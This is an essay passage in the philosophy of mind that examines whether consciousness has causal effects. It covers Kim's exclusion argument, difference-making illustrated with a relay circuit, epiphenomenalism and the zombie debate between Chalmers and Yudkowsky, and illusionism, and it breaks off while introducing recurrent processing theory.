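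### The evidence for causal closure

Premise 2 is an empirical claim. In 1847 the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that energy is conserved throughout nature, partly to rule out a special vital force in living bodies. Around 1900 Wilbur Atwater and his colleagues shut volunteers in a sealed chamber for days at a time. The volunteers gave off as much energy as they got from food, to within about one per cent. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the electrical impulse in a squid's nerve fibre by the movement of ions across its membrane. Researchers have studied neurons intensively since then without needing any force unknown to physics.

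This is good inductive evidence, but it has gaps. A resting person gives off roughly 100 watts, so an error of one per cent is about a watt. Opening a single ion channel in a neuron takes less than a billionth of a billionth of a joule, which is far too little for Atwater's chamber to have detected. Conservation of energy also doesn't imply closure. A force can change a particle's direction without changing its energy, as a magnetic field does. And the law applies only to systems that nothing outside acts on, while an interactionist will deny that the brain is one.

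Quantum mechanics further complicates the claim of closure, because on the usual interpretation the physical past fixes only the chances of what happens next. Closure then requires that nothing non-physical alters those chances, and nobody has checked this in a living brain. Some interactionists have suggested that consciousness acts where closure hasn't been tested, but the lack of a test isn't evidence that it does.

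It is also unclear what "physical" means in premise 2. In *Does the exclusion argument put any pressure on dualism?*, List and Stoljar consider two definitions. If the physical is whatever the true theories of our own world describe, closure fails in a world just like ours except that another property plays the role of mass, even though nothing mental interferes there. If the physical is whatever a true theory of some possible world describes, closure could hold in worlds where physicalism seems false. They set the problem aside, as most people in the debate do.

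### Causes as things that make a difference

Non-reductive physicalists usually focus on premise 3. In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon, Sophie, who has learned to peck at red targets and nothing else. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) explains that Yablo thought it better to say that red caused the peck than that scarlet did, because mentioning only scarlet leaves out that she would have pecked at other reds too. He called red the more proportional cause. He also made the stronger claim that red, not scarlet, was the cause here.

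Kim faces a problem even if we don't accept the stronger claim. The target's scarlet colour was enough to make Sophie peck, but few people would conclude that its redness was irrelevant. The two properties are distinct, since a crimson target is red but not scarlet. But anything scarlet must also be red, so the target's scarlet colour doesn't rule out its redness as a cause of the pecking.

Yablo's example fits the common idea that, roughly, if one thing causes another, then changing the first in the right way is a way of changing the second (*Causation and Manipulability*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies (2008) use a related account, on which a cause is a difference-maker. Roughly, A makes a difference to B if B would be present if A were present and absent if A were absent.

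Both accounts are easier to judge with a system simple enough to work out completely. One such system is a relay, a switch that stays on only while a signal reaches it, wired in one of four ways. In A1, a red cable carries the relay's output back to its input, and in A2 a blue cable does the same. In B1 the red cable ends in an unused socket instead, as does the blue cable in B2. When a brief pulse reaches the relay in A1 or A2, the closed loop keeps the relay on, so a trace of the pulse remains after it ends. In B1 and B2 the loop is open, so the relay switches off and no trace remains.

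| What you set | Chance of memory | Chance of memory if you set the alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring A1, rather than one of the other three at random | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Loop closed, rather than open | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The 1/3 comes from A2, the only one of the other three wirings that has memory. Knowing whether the loop is closed is more useful for controlling the system's memory than knowing whether the wiring is A1.

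List and Menzies would ask what happens in the alternatives closest to the actual situation. If the loop weren't closed, the system wouldn't remember, so the loop makes a difference. If the wiring weren't A1, the result would depend on what replaced it. Perhaps the closest alternative is the same loop with the other cable. The system would then still remember, so A1 would fail the second half of the test. This would reverse the exclusion, because the exact wiring would now be ruled out as a cause.

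### What the example assumes

The numbers depend on giving the three alternatives to A1 equal probability. If people only ever changed an A1 system by unplugging its red cable, the alternative would always be B1, and A1 would make as much difference as the closed loop does.

The example also assumes that all closed loops behave alike. Suppose the blue cable is faulty, so A2 gives memory only half the time. Closing the loop with a random cable then gives memory with probability 3/4, and opening it gives 0, a difference of 3/4. Setting A1 still gives memory with probability 1, while setting one of the other three at random gives 1/6, a difference of 5/6. The exact wiring now makes more difference than the category. With these equal weights, the category makes the larger difference only if A2 gives memory more than 60 per cent of the time.

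This agrees with List and Menzies's conclusion that the exclusion principle is contingent, so we can't decide by reflection alone whether a higher-level property has effects. A category of brain structure could be a real cause of behaviour if most structures within it had similar effects. Neuroscientists would have to find out whether any category we might call "conscious" meets this condition. A category that people drew up for moral reasons might well contain structures with little in common.

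The category doesn't contain more information than the wiring. If you know which of the four wirings the system has, you can predict its memory perfectly. The category did better in the table only because the table compared it with a yes-or-no question about A1. Its advantage over the full list of wirings is that it is more concise. Naming one of four wirings takes two bits of information, and only one of them matters for memory.

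### Objections to the difference-making reply

Kim understood causation as production, in which a cause brings about its effect through a process running from one to the other. In A1, the current in the red cable keeps the relay on, and the wiring's belonging to a category adds no current. List and Stoljar acknowledge that on this understanding the exact physical state can be a cause even if the effect would have happened without it. So difference-making doesn't refute Kim's argument about production.

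This seems a small concession for structure, though. The current in the red cable keeps the relay on because it goes round the loop. Whether you call that a fact about production or about which features matter, the loop makes a difference to the outcome. The brick's being a birthday present doesn't, since an ordinary brick would also have broken the window.

The philosopher James Woodward defines causes by interventions. To test whether something is a cause, an experimenter normally changes it while holding the other possible causes fixed. A technical objection is that the category can't pass this test, because you can't open the loop while holding the wiring fixed at A1. Woodward answers that the experimenter needn't hold fixed what the category itself depends on. He maintains in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011) that properties can then have effects even though they supervene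 on other properties and aren't identical with them. Critics say that the relaxed test either doesn't apply to such cases or makes the causal claims meaningless. But we relax the test all the time. If a shelf collapses under its books, nobody denies that their total weight caused the collapse just because we can't change the total while keeping the weight of every book the same.

Supporters of the general approach disagree among themselves. In *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument*, Woodward disagrees with Menzies about the role of proportionality in explaining what causation is. In *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, Jäger raises two objections to List and Menzies's account, develops an alternative from Yablo's work, and questions whether the exclusion principle is false for difference-makers.

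Yablo thought that mental properties are related to physical ones as red is to scarlet. *Crimson brain, red mind* objects that specific properties related to general ones in this way must exclude one another, as scarlet excludes crimson, and must not fall under several unrelated general properties. The relay's wirings do exclude one another, but A1 falls under two unrelated general properties, having a closed loop and having a red cable. This objection doesn't affect the calculation about the relay, which didn't use the comparison with colours.

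Another worry is that if the exact wiring isn't a cause of memory, the memory has no cause at the lowest physical level, so causal closure fails. A structural theorist can accept this because a closed loop is a physical arrangement, so the memory still has a physical cause, though one described less finely. A dualist who wanted to put experience in the place of the loop could not give this reply, because dualists hold that experience isn't physical.

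### Whether the same reply helps a further property

Suppose that, by a basic law of nature, every closed loop has a faint experience. The experience, like the loop, is then present whenever the system remembers and absent whenever it forgets. Someone might conclude that the experience makes the same difference to the system's behaviour as the loop does.

But a property dualist thinks that, in a world with different laws, we could in principle remove the experience and keep the loop. If that world had the same physical rules, the relay would still keep itself on, so the chance of memory is 1 with or without the experience. We can't make the same comparison for the category, because no change in the laws could keep the wiring at A1 and leave the loop open.

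List and Stoljar think that dualists can resist this argument. Causal claims, they say, depend on what happens in worlds with our laws, and a world where the loop lacks experience may be arbitrarily remote from ours. If two properties always occur together by law, it is natural to say that either both are sufficient causes or neither is. In their example, a junior lecturer loses his job because the university rejects his tenure application. By a reliable social regularity, the most successful professors always sit on the committee that decides. So those professors' judgement also caused him to lose his job, even though other people could have decided under different by-laws.

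The example helps dualists less than it seems to. The professors' judgement caused the dismissal because the professors were the committee, and the university made its decision through them. By contrast, if a basic law made every closed loop give off a faint violet light that affected nothing, the light would accompany memory as reliably as the loop did, but it would be odd to call the light a cause of the memory. List and Stoljar could answer that a cause must also be connected to its effect in the right way, and they admit that this raises large questions. A dualist would then have to show that experience, unlike the light, is connected to behaviour in the right way.

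List and Stoljar claim only that someone already convinced of dualism has a reply to Kim. They don't address the more modest argument that if a brain state causes you to wince, we have no reason to suppose that a separate pain does too. The relay supports this argument. The difference-making reply gives us a reason to count a category of structure as a cause, because intervening on the structure changes the result. But if a further property occurs wherever the structure does, any intervention on that property is also an intervention on the structure, so we learn nothing about the property when the result changes.

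### What the pattern itself causes

Identifying consciousness with a structure may not explain how consciousness affects behaviour. In *Causal-Pattern Theories of Consciousness*, Barnden raises a problem for any theory on which a process is conscious only if the causation inside it follows a certain pattern. He thinks these theories include integrated information theory, global workspace theory and some other well-known ones.

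Suppose the relay's output controls a bell that rings while the relay is on. The bell would also ring if you held the relay on with your finger. The relay's state at that moment causes the ringing, whether a loop or a finger produced that state. Barnden says the same about neurons. A network's effects on the rest of the body depend on how active its outgoing neurons are from moment to moment, so any other pattern of causation that produced the same activity would have had the same effects.

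You could still say that the process caused the ringing, but Barnden compares this to saying that a storm destroyed a house when a tornado within it did the damage. The storm is a cause only because it includes a smaller cause that was sufficient. If the loop keeps the relay on and the relay rings the bell, then the loop indirectly causes the ringing. But Barnden warns against concluding that the loop's *causing* the relay to stay on causes the ringing.

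Kim's argument applies only to properties distinct from physical ones, so an identity theorist can avoid it. Barnden's challenge remains, because it compares two physical things, a pattern of causation and the state it produces. Causal functionalists, who define a mental state by its causes and effects, avoid the challenge as long as they put no further conditions on the causation inside the state.

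Barnden is especially interested in the consequences for evolution. Suppose that an animal does better if it acts on consciously formed intentions, perhaps because conscious reasoning is more careful. The mechanism that moves its limbs responds to the intention it receives, however that intention arose. If the same network sometimes forms intentions unconsciously, as people may do when they drive a familiar road, those intentions will move the limbs too. The animal would need some way to mark the conscious ones, and theorists would have to explain how the marking evolved.

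Barnden suggests several replies the theorists could make. A global workspace might use less energy than other ways of combining information, or be easier for evolution to produce. Conscious processing might happen to leave stronger activity behind, which other mechanisms could detect. He presents his argument as a challenge to fill in such details rather than a refutation.

Barnden's argument that the pattern is dispensable doesn't seem to show that the pattern has no effects. By the same reasoning, striking a match would have no effects because it is dispensable once you have the flame, yet people start fires by striking matches. With the loop open and no finger on the relay, the bell would stop soon after the pulse, so the loop does affect the ringing. But Barnden is right that it does so only through the states it produces. A theory that ties consciousness to the pattern therefore has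 to accept that anything else producing those states would do just as well.

### Causes that are themselves causings

Barnden's own answer is **meta-causation**, in which one thing's causing another is itself a cause. For example, if John makes Mary cry, their mother may be angry because John made her cry, not only because she is crying. Similarly, Barnden proposes that when some neurons cause others to fire, this causing could itself act on the mechanism that moves the limbs. These instances of causing would have to act together for the pattern as a whole to have the effect.

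Barnden has a separate reason for thinking that causation matters to consciousness. A machine might step through a series of states while it is conscious, and an engineer might later load the same states into it one at a time. Because the parts would no longer affect one another, she could replace them between steps and remove the wires connecting them. The states would follow one another like the positions of a flagpole's moving shadow, none of which produces the next. Barnden finds it hard to believe that such a series would be conscious. He concludes that the causation must matter to the process itself, and he thinks meta-causation explains how it could.

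Few theories of causation allow a causal relation to be a cause itself. If a cause passes on a quantity such as momentum, as some philosophers think, then the passing of momentum would need momentum of its own to pass on. On difference-making accounts, we would have to say what would have happened if some other claim about what would have happened had been false. Barnden thinks that theories on which causes are facts, situations or events have more room for the idea, though he finds it hard to believe that physical reality consists partly of facts.

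A more basic difficulty is that physicists predict what a system will do next from its present state and surroundings. If a finger and a loop leave the relay and everything around it in exactly the same state, the bell will behave the same way under known physical laws. For meta-causation to make a difference, either the causing must be part of the present state, or the laws must depend on how the state came about. Barnden seems willing to treat causation as part of the physical state, but he doesn't say how anyone could detect it. The example of the mother doesn't help, because she can be angry with John only if she saw or heard evidence of what he did.

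### Separating causation from physical law

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Causal Stance*, think Kim's argument goes wrong earlier, in its use of the word "cause". On their reading, Kim equates closure with physical determinism, the claim that the laws and the physical state of the world at one time fix its state at later times. But physicists' equations don't distinguish causes from effects. In Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, so you can calculate the force from the acceleration as easily as the acceleration from the force.

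To describe causes, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi add a notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses. Writing *a* := *f*/*m* means that the force sets the acceleration, and not the other way round. In the same way, the temperature of a room sets the reading on a thermometer, but moving the needle doesn't warm the room. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi call a description by physical laws the Physical Stance and a description by one-way dependence the Causal Stance. They think that physical states can determine one another completely in the Physical Stance, and that mental states are among the causes in the Causal Stance.

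They develop an example, the Dual-Laws Model, in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*. At the lower level are the states of neurons and synapses. Groups of these form networks, and the model treats each network as a mathematical function that turns one signal into another. At the higher level, a sequence *c* selects some of the networks and puts them in order, which defines an equation that they should satisfy. The equation might require, for example, that applying two networks in either order gives the same result. Given an input *d*, the system measures how far the networks are from satisfying the equation:

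err := e_c(d)

Feedback then adjusts the neurons and synapses in the selected networks to reduce this error. If *c* changes, the equation changes, and the feedback starts adjusting the same neurons towards a different goal. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi count the change in the equation as a cause that acts from the whole on its parts. They think consciousness requires such a mechanism, and that once present it affects the neurons indirectly by changing which networks the system selects.

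In their paper on questions for theories of consciousness, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi distinguish changing the input to a rule from changing the rule. Sending the relay a pulse changes its input, while closing the loop changes how the relay responds to every pulse. Engineers do both, and there seems to be no good reason to call only the change of input a cause.

They are also right that closure doesn't follow from determinism without some view about what causes are. But Kim could restate his worry without the word "cause". If you replace := with an ordinary equals sign, the Dual-Laws Model becomes a single system whose physical states fix all its later physical states. Physical circuits also store the sequence *c*. Kim could ask what consciousness adds to a future that those circuits already fix, and saying that consciousness is a cause in another vocabulary wouldn't answer him.

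Ohmura and Kuniyoshi reply that Kim considered a single higher-level property, while their model has a whole level of such properties, and the properties of the selected networks don't determine which networks the system selects. But other physical states do determine the selection, so Kim could apply his argument to the higher level as a whole. The model is better understood as a detailed case of structural causation, like a thermostat that can change its own target. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi say they take no position on phenomenal qualities considered in isolation, and nothing in the model requires the feedback to feel like anything.

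### Consciousness as the inner nature of what has the structure

A property dualist who accepts closure could try to place experience inside the physical cause instead of beside it. **Russellian monism**, which Chalmers calls type-F monism, is attractive because it allows this. If the inner nature underlying an electron's charge is experience, or something simpler that makes up experience, then that inner nature acts whenever the electron repels another. Closure then holds, and no effect has two competing causes.

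On this view, experience is something like the water in Block's hydraulic computer. A diagram could show every pipe and valve without mentioning the water, but the computer would not work without it. It is less clear whether this gives consciousness the effects we care about. The computer would give the same answers if the pipes held another liquid that flowed in the same way. Similarly, if another inner nature could support the same physical behaviour, replacing experience with it would make no difference to what anyone did. Experience would then do no better than the violet light on the test of difference-making, but it would do much better on Kim's standard of production, because it would be part of what produces the behaviour.

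Some Russellian monists deny that experience is replaceable in this way. Mørch has defended the idea that pain by its nature makes whoever feels it try to avoid it. If so, you could not replace pain with pleasure and keep the behaviour the same, and the feel of pain would explain why we pull our hands away. But even then, something with no feel might have the same power to make us pull away, unless only experiences can have powers. Mørch's idea is also easier to believe about a person in pain than about an electron, which physicists don't describe as trying to avoid anything.

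Russellian monism also has to connect the inner natures of particles with a person's experience. If the inner natures of the particles in your brain are enough to move your hand, your headache still needs some role in moving it. A Russellian monist could say that the headache is those natures in a certain arrangement, and give the same reply that worked for the closed loop. But nobody has yet explained how the inner natures of particles make up a headache, whereas we can see how cables make up a loop.

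## Why we talk about consciousness if it does nothing

A dualist who can't find a way for experience to affect behaviour may have to accept epiphenomenalism, the view that experience has no effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher G. F. Stout thought this "prima facie incredible to Common Sense". If it were true, people's bodies would still have gone through the motions of building bridges, speaking in Parliament and arguing about materialism even if nobody had ever experienced anything. The example of arguing about materialism is especially awkward for epiphenomenalists, since they argue about consciousness themselves.

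### The paradox of phenomenal judgment

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers calls this difficulty the **paradox of phenomenal judgment**. He imagines his zombie twin, who says he loves deep greens and purples and writes chapter after chapter about the mysteries of experience. If the physical world is causally closed, some physical process explains why the twin writes those chapters. The same process occurs in Chalmers, so it also explains why he writes his, without any appeal to his experience. Chalmers found this "at once delightful and disturbing", but not obviously fatal to dualism.

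Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and human reasoning, argues in *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008) that our talk about consciousness refutes epiphenomenalism. He suspects that zombies seem easy to imagine because people think of consciousness as a silent listener. When you find that the orange juice has run out, a voice in your head says so, and it seems the voice could carry on with nobody listening. But if you turn your attention to the listening itself, the voice soon says "I am aware that I am aware", and you can say it out loud, so the listener now seems to be affecting the voice.

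He compares this to a black box that aliens have left in your living room. You poke it, nothing happens, and you wrongly conclude that it has no effects. It does have effects, because you can see it. If the aliens had also left a second box that had no effects, you would have no idea it was there.

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. If consciousness has no physical effects, it plays no part in causing anyone to say "I am conscious".
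2. If something plays no part in causing what people say about it, they can be right about it only by luck.
3. People who say that they are conscious are not right only by luck.
4. Therefore, consciousness has physical effects.

Premise 1 is hard to deny, because speaking is a physical event. To support premise 2, Yudkowsky considers the "outer Chalmers", his name for the part of Chalmers that types his books. This part works the same way in the zombie world, where what it types about consciousness is false. It therefore seems to reach its conclusions unreliably, and they happen to be true in our world because of a separate law of nature.

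### Chalmers's response

Chalmers replied in a comment under the essay that Yudkowsky had argued against epiphenomenalism, not against the possibility of zombies. Chalmers accepts that zombies are possible but doesn't favour epiphenomenalism over interactionism or Russellian monism. He knew of no conclusive argument against epiphenomenalism, but if Yudkowsky had found one, dualists could still choose either of the other two views.

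*P-Zombies Would Report Qualia* notes that the two men agree that people have experiences. They disagree about whether anyone who thinks zombies are possible must be an epiphenomenalist. Yudkowsky said yes. He argued that if consciousness helps to make a neuron fire, a world without consciousness can't contain all the causes of that firing, so its zombies would be writing papers on consciousness "for literally no reason".

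Chalmers seems to be right about this. Suppose a pain makes a certain neuron fire in our world. In another possible world, the same neuron could still fire at the same moment with no cause, or with some other non-physical cause. That world would be strange, but it would contain all our physics and no experience, which is all the zombie argument requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says that people who believe in zombies can be interactionists. Yudkowsky reaches his conclusion by requiring the zombie world to contain every cause of what we observe, whereas Chalmers requires it only to match ours physically.

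Yudkowsky's argument is still a problem for dualists who accept causal closure. They can't be interactionists, so if they also reject Russellian monism, epiphenomenalism is almost the only option left.

### Speech and experience with a common cause

William Robinson, who defends epiphenomenalism, rejects premise 2. He thinks a brain event causes both your pain and your saying "that hurts". If brain events of that kind always cause both, your words are good evidence of your pain even though the pain didn't produce them. Frank Jackson made a similar point when he was a dualist. If you read in one newspaper that a football team won, you can be confident that a rival newspaper reported the win too, even though neither copied the other, because both sent reporters to the match.

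So premise 2 is false as it stands. You also know that the sun will rise tomorrow, though tomorrow's sunrise hasn't caused you to believe anything.

But you can buy both newspapers and compare them. It is harder to compare people's words with their experiences, even in your own case. If epiphenomenalism is true, then when you feel a pain and hear yourself complain, your brain would have led you to say that the two matched even if there had been no pain.

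Yudkowsky gives an example of a check that is useless for this reason. A machine inspects itself while counting sheep and finds a part that adds two and two to make five. It concludes that the part is faulty but that, by a lucky coincidence, two and two really are five, so it should leave the part alone. Yudkowsky thinks a machine should check whether each part works reliably instead of comparing its beliefs with one another.

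An epiphenomenalist could answer that we learn about the world by looking at it, even though nobody can check their senses without relying on them. But chairs help explain why people report seeing them, and epiphenomenalists deny that pains help explain why people report pains. Robinson's reply therefore shows that our reports could be reliable, but we need another reason to think they are.

The philosopher Richard Chappell, who was sympathetic to epiphenomenalism, objected to Yudkowsky's description of the match between words and experience as a miracle. He said that a law of nature guarantees the match, and that it is no more miraculous than the constants of physics. In *Zombie Responses*, Yudkowsky answered that the law itself is the improbable part. Epiphenomenalists believe in an inner world of experience and an outer world that produces talk about consciousness for unrelated reasons,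 so they have to add the assumption that the two match.

Epiphenomenalism is slightly less extravagant than it may sound. Physicalists also think that talk about consciousness has a physical explanation, so epiphenomenalists assume nothing extra there. They add only experience as a further property and a law that connects it with the brain. Any property dualist who thinks that the brain produces experience has to add something similar, but an interactionist can at least use these additions to explain why people talk about experience.

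### Knowledge by acquaintance

Chalmers thinks that we are directly acquainted with our experiences and that "it is having the experiences that justifies the beliefs", so his own answer doesn't depend on a common cause. His zombie twin has an identical brain but no experiences, so the twin's beliefs aren't justified. One objection is that this leaves Chalmers's brain with no justification. He replies that the question is whether he himself is justified, and that if dualism is true, there is more to him than his brain.

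This is a reasonable account of how you know about a headache while you have it, but it doesn't explain how you remember yesterday's headache, which is over and, on this view, left no trace in your brain. Nor does it explain how people who read Chalmers's book know about his experiences, since they aren't acquainted with them. In both cases the epiphenomenalist has to go back to Robinson's common cause. Acquaintance with your present experiences might then give you some reason to believe in the law that Robinson needs. The resulting position is consistent, but it offers little to persuade someone who doubts that acquaintance can justify a belief without affecting the brain.

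Chappell also suggested, more radically, that the zombie's words are meaningless, so the outer Chalmers reaches no conclusions at all, justified or unjustified. If monkeys at typewriters happened to produce a copy of Chalmers's book, they wouldn't have argued for anything. Another commenter pointed out that you would have to search through huge amounts of gibberish to find such a copy, so your own selection would explain why it made sense. Nobody has to search through a zombie's output to find the parts that make sense.

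Chappell's suggestion that a zombie's words mean nothing also seems wrong for words that aren't about experience. Yudkowsky imagines one machine that draws a map of Texas and another that flies over the state to check whether the highways are where the map shows them. The map can be accurate even if neither machine is conscious. The suggestion is more plausible if it is limited to words about experience, since a zombie has never had any experiences.

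In *Zombie Responses*, Yudkowsky suggests that "consciousness" refers to whatever makes people say that they have inward awareness. A zombie world would contain all the causes of what people say, so on this definition it would contain consciousness, which makes a zombie world impossible. But dualists think they can pick out their experience by how it feels, without mentioning what it causes. They have no reason to accept his definition unless he can show that they are wrong.

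### Which positions escape

| Position | Does consciousness help cause what people say about it? | What its supporters still have to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Classification of structure, or identity with it | Yes, as something in the brain | That a full account of the brain leaves no feeling out |
| Interactionism | Yes, as a non-physical cause | That causal closure is false |
| Russellian monism | Yes, as the inner nature of physical causes | That the inner nature matters to what people say |
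| Epiphenomenalism | No | That people can know about experience anyway |
| Illusionism | No, because the special property people describe doesn't exist | That introspection is badly mistaken |

Physicalists can most easily explain why we talk about consciousness, because they count pain among the physical causes of our complaints about it. Russellian monists can fully explain our talk only if nothing but experience could have supported the same physics. If something else could have, you could have said "I am conscious" without being conscious.

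### The meta-problem

In 2018 Chalmers named the **meta-problem** of consciousness, which is to explain why we judge that consciousness is hard to explain. Explaining why people say "I am in pain" doesn't solve it, because someone can have a toothache without finding toothaches mysterious. We would still have to explain why so many people add that no account of the brain could capture what pain is like. Judging is something the brain does, so the meta-problem is one of the problems Chalmers calls easy, and physicalists and dualists can work on it together.

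Chalmers sketched an answer in *The Conscious Mind*. Imagine a machine that sorts objects by colour. Its speech system receives the result, "red" or "green", but no information about wavelengths or how the result was calculated. If you ask the machine how it tells red things from green ones, it can only say that they look different, and it can't explain what the difference is. Perhaps people say that colours have an indescribable quality because their brains give them similarly limited information.

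This can't be the whole answer. You can often remember a name without knowing how you did it, yet you don't conclude that physics can't explain memory. A full answer would have to explain why we treat colours and pains so differently from names.

### Illusionism

Illusionists think no hard problem will remain once we have solved the meta-problem. The philosopher Keith Frankish, who set out the view in 2016, wants to replace the hard problem with the "illusion problem" of explaining why experience seems to have properties that no physical process could have. He thinks introspection gives us a simplified picture of complicated brain states, and that we mistake the simplicity of the picture for a simple quality in the states themselves.

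Illusionists use the paradox of phenomenal judgment to argue that if physical processes would make us believe in indescribable qualities whether or not we had any, our belief gives us no reason to think that we do. Similarly, a fuel gauge stuck on "full" gives you no reason to think the tank is full, even if it is, because it would show the same thing if the tank were empty. Illusionists therefore reject premise 3 of Yudkowsky's argument as it applies to these qualities.

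Chalmers takes this argument seriously, but he thinks acquaintance gives us a reason the gauge doesn't have. A physicalist can instead answer that if an experience is a brain process, an explanation that mentions only brain processes may already include the experience under another name. The argument is therefore strongest against epiphenomenalists, who agree that the explanation leaves experience out.

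Frankish's illusionism denies only that pain has a private quality over and above everything it does. He accepts that people who burn themselves are in pain, that they suffer, and that we should help them. Similarly, someone can deny that a rainbow is a coloured arch standing in a field and still accept that people see rainbows. Dennett, who held a similar view, added that dogs don't think there is something it is like to be them, so they have no hard problem to solve. A dog with a broken leg can still be in pain, since suffering doesn't require a theory of pain.

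Critics reply that this leaves out what matters most about pain. In their view, anyone who seems to themselves to be in agony is in agony. Illusionists answer that "seems" here means your brain represents you as having a certain quality, and that a representation can be false. Both sides can agree about everything the person with the burn does and says, and still disagree about whether the illusionist's description leaves anything out.

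The philosopher François Kammerer, himself an illusionist, has pointed out that if consciousness is an illusion, it is unusually hard to accept as one. Two lines of the same length can still look unequal after you measure them, but you can easily make sense of the idea that they only look unequal. Most people can't make sense of the idea that they only seem to feel pain. An illusionist has to explain that reaction too, and no one has yet given an explanation that most philosophers accept.

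### Pleasure, pain and natural selection

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James offered a different argument that feelings have effects. He observed that pleasures usually go with things that are good for us and pains with things that harm us. If feelings affect behaviour, natural selection can explain this, because animals that enjoyed being burned would soon have died out. James saw no reason why, if feelings did nothing, burning shouldn't be delightful and breathing agony. He knew of exceptions, such as the pleasures of drunkenness, but thought they were limited to experiences that are neither vital nor universal.

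Epiphenomenalists can use Barnden's point that consciousness would spread along with useful brain states even if it did nothing itself. Jackson compared such a feature to the weight of a polar bear's coat. The coat evolved because it was warm, and warm coats are heavy because they are thick, but the weight itself did nothing to help the bear survive.

The comparison with a thick coat explains how a useless feature can spread, but it doesn't fully answer James. Anyone who knew what the coat was made of could work out that it would be heavy. Dualists think nobody could work out from the state of a burned animal's brain that the burn hurts. They say a basic law connects that state with pain, so James can ask why the law doesn't connect it with pleasure instead.

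Interactionists can't fully answer this question either. Suppose the basic laws had made pain draw animals towards things and pleasure drive them away. Natural selection would then have favoured animals that found food painful and burns delightful. For James's explanation to work, pain must also make you try to avoid it whatever the laws are. Mørch thinks it does. Many physicalists can say something similar. If part of what makes a state painful is that it drives you away from its cause, a state that drew you towards a flame wouldn't be pain.

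### Psychophysical harmony

Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett have recently developed a more general argument from what they call **psychophysical harmony**, the fit between our experiences and what our brains and bodies do. Pain goes with behaviour that makes sense for someone in pain, and people mostly describe their experiences correctly. They think this fit would be extraordinary luck if nothing explained it, and they take it as evidence for God.

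The argument is meant to apply to physicalism as well as dualism. On this argument, even if pain is necessarily identical with a certain brain process, we couldn't have known this in advance, and many less fortunate identities would have seemed just as likely. This is a fair point against physicalists who leave the identity unexplained, but it has less force against those who define pain partly by what it makes us do.

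It is also hard to say how unlikely the harmony between feeling and behaviour is. Suppose ten kinds of sensation could each have felt good or bad. If each was settled independently, with even odds, the chance of all ten fitting our behaviour was 1 in 1,024. But if a single law determines how everything feels, depending on whether the brain is driving the animal towards something or away from it, there were only two possible laws, and the chance was 1 in 2. Nobody knows which way of counting possible laws is better, or whether either is any good.

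A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that the existence of many universes wouldn't explain the harmony between our experiences and our behaviour. Some people use many universes to explain the apparent fine-tuning of physics for life, since we would naturally find ourselves in a universe where life is possible. But people whose experiences didn't fit their behaviour could still be conscious, so we wouldn't have to find ourselves in a harmonious universe.

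Epiphenomenalists also have trouble using harmony as evidence. In a universe where burns felt delightful but people behaved as they do here, people would still say that burns were horrible. So an epiphenomenalist can't learn from what people say that our universe is harmonious, and she has to appeal to acquaintance again.

### Whether zombies are fine-tuned

In the preprint *On the Causal Efficacy of Qualia*, Brownstein (2025) argues from physics that experience has effects. He imagines an island whose inhabitants have been zombies since birth and have never met a conscious being. He thinks they would be extremely unlikely to start describing colours and sensations, because they would have nowhere to get the information from. He concludes that our experiences must have put this information into the physical world, perhaps by influencing which of several possible quantum outcomes occurs.

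Brownstein supports this with a thought experiment. He imagines a world containing zombies who talk about experience, and traces the motion of every particle back to some earlier time. He then changes the particles' positions at that time slightly and at random, within the limits that quantum mechanics allows, and lets the world run forward again. He says the zombies will no longer make the same statements about their experience. He takes this to show that zombies are fine-tuned, meaning they talk as they do only because of an improbable arrangement of particles at the start.

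He doesn't calculate how improbable the arrangement is, and the thought experiment doesn't show that it is improbable in a way that matters. If you toss a coin fifty times, any exact sequence has about a one in a quadrillion chance of occurring, but the chance of getting between twenty and thirty heads is almost nine in ten. Any exact history of the world is likewise improbable, including one that contains only gravel. We need to know how often physical creatures like us would say something or other about experience.

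Brownstein imagines a billiards player who pots every ball with one stroke, and says that if you traced the balls backwards, you would find hidden information about the result in the position and speed of the cue ball. That is true, but you would find the same kind of information if the balls had just scattered around the table, and no experience had to guide the cue ball in either case.

The random changes might stop people from talking about experience for reasons unrelated to experience. If you made them early enough in the Earth's history, human beings might never evolve, and then nobody would talk about anything. If you made them a moment before someone answered a question, she would probably give the same answer. Brownstein assumes that the talk would stop without experience, but he needs to establish this. If something like the colour-sorting machine explains why we describe experience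 as we do, the zombies on the island might well come to describe it too.

To turn the argument into evidence, he would need to compare two probabilities:

P(people talk about experience | experience has effects) ÷ P(people talk about experience | experience has no effects)

Our talk about consciousness would support his view only if this ratio were greater than 1. He has no estimate of the denominator, and he can't estimate the numerator without saying which quantum outcomes experience makes more likely and by how much.

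He also proposes a test for consciousness that causes trouble for his own argument. Brownstein thinks a computer probably isn't conscious if it still says it is after small random changes to its starting state, since its words didn't depend on fine-tuning. But people keep saying they are conscious even though the molecules in their brains are never arranged in quite the same way twice, which suggests that their words don't depend on fine-tuning either. Brownstein could reply that experience steers the brain afresh each time. He accepts that quantum events in the brain should then depart from the usual probabilities, but he doesn't say by how much and reports no measurement of it.

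## The same behaviour from different connections

If consciousness is a connection structure, the structure can help to cause what people say about it. But a system with different connections could say the same things, just as the two tollbooths raised their barriers after the same number of coins. On some theories, only one of two such systems might be conscious. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) calls these **causal structure theories** and argues that no experiment could support one.

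### Recurrent processing theory

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme proposed **recurrent processing theory**. When you look at a picture, signals first travel forward through the visual areas of your brain. Lamme thinks you experience nothing at this stage, and that you become conscious of the picture when later areas send signals back to earlier ones and the two begin to affect each other. As Doerig and colleagues describe the theory, this recurrent processing is necessary and sufficient for consciousness.

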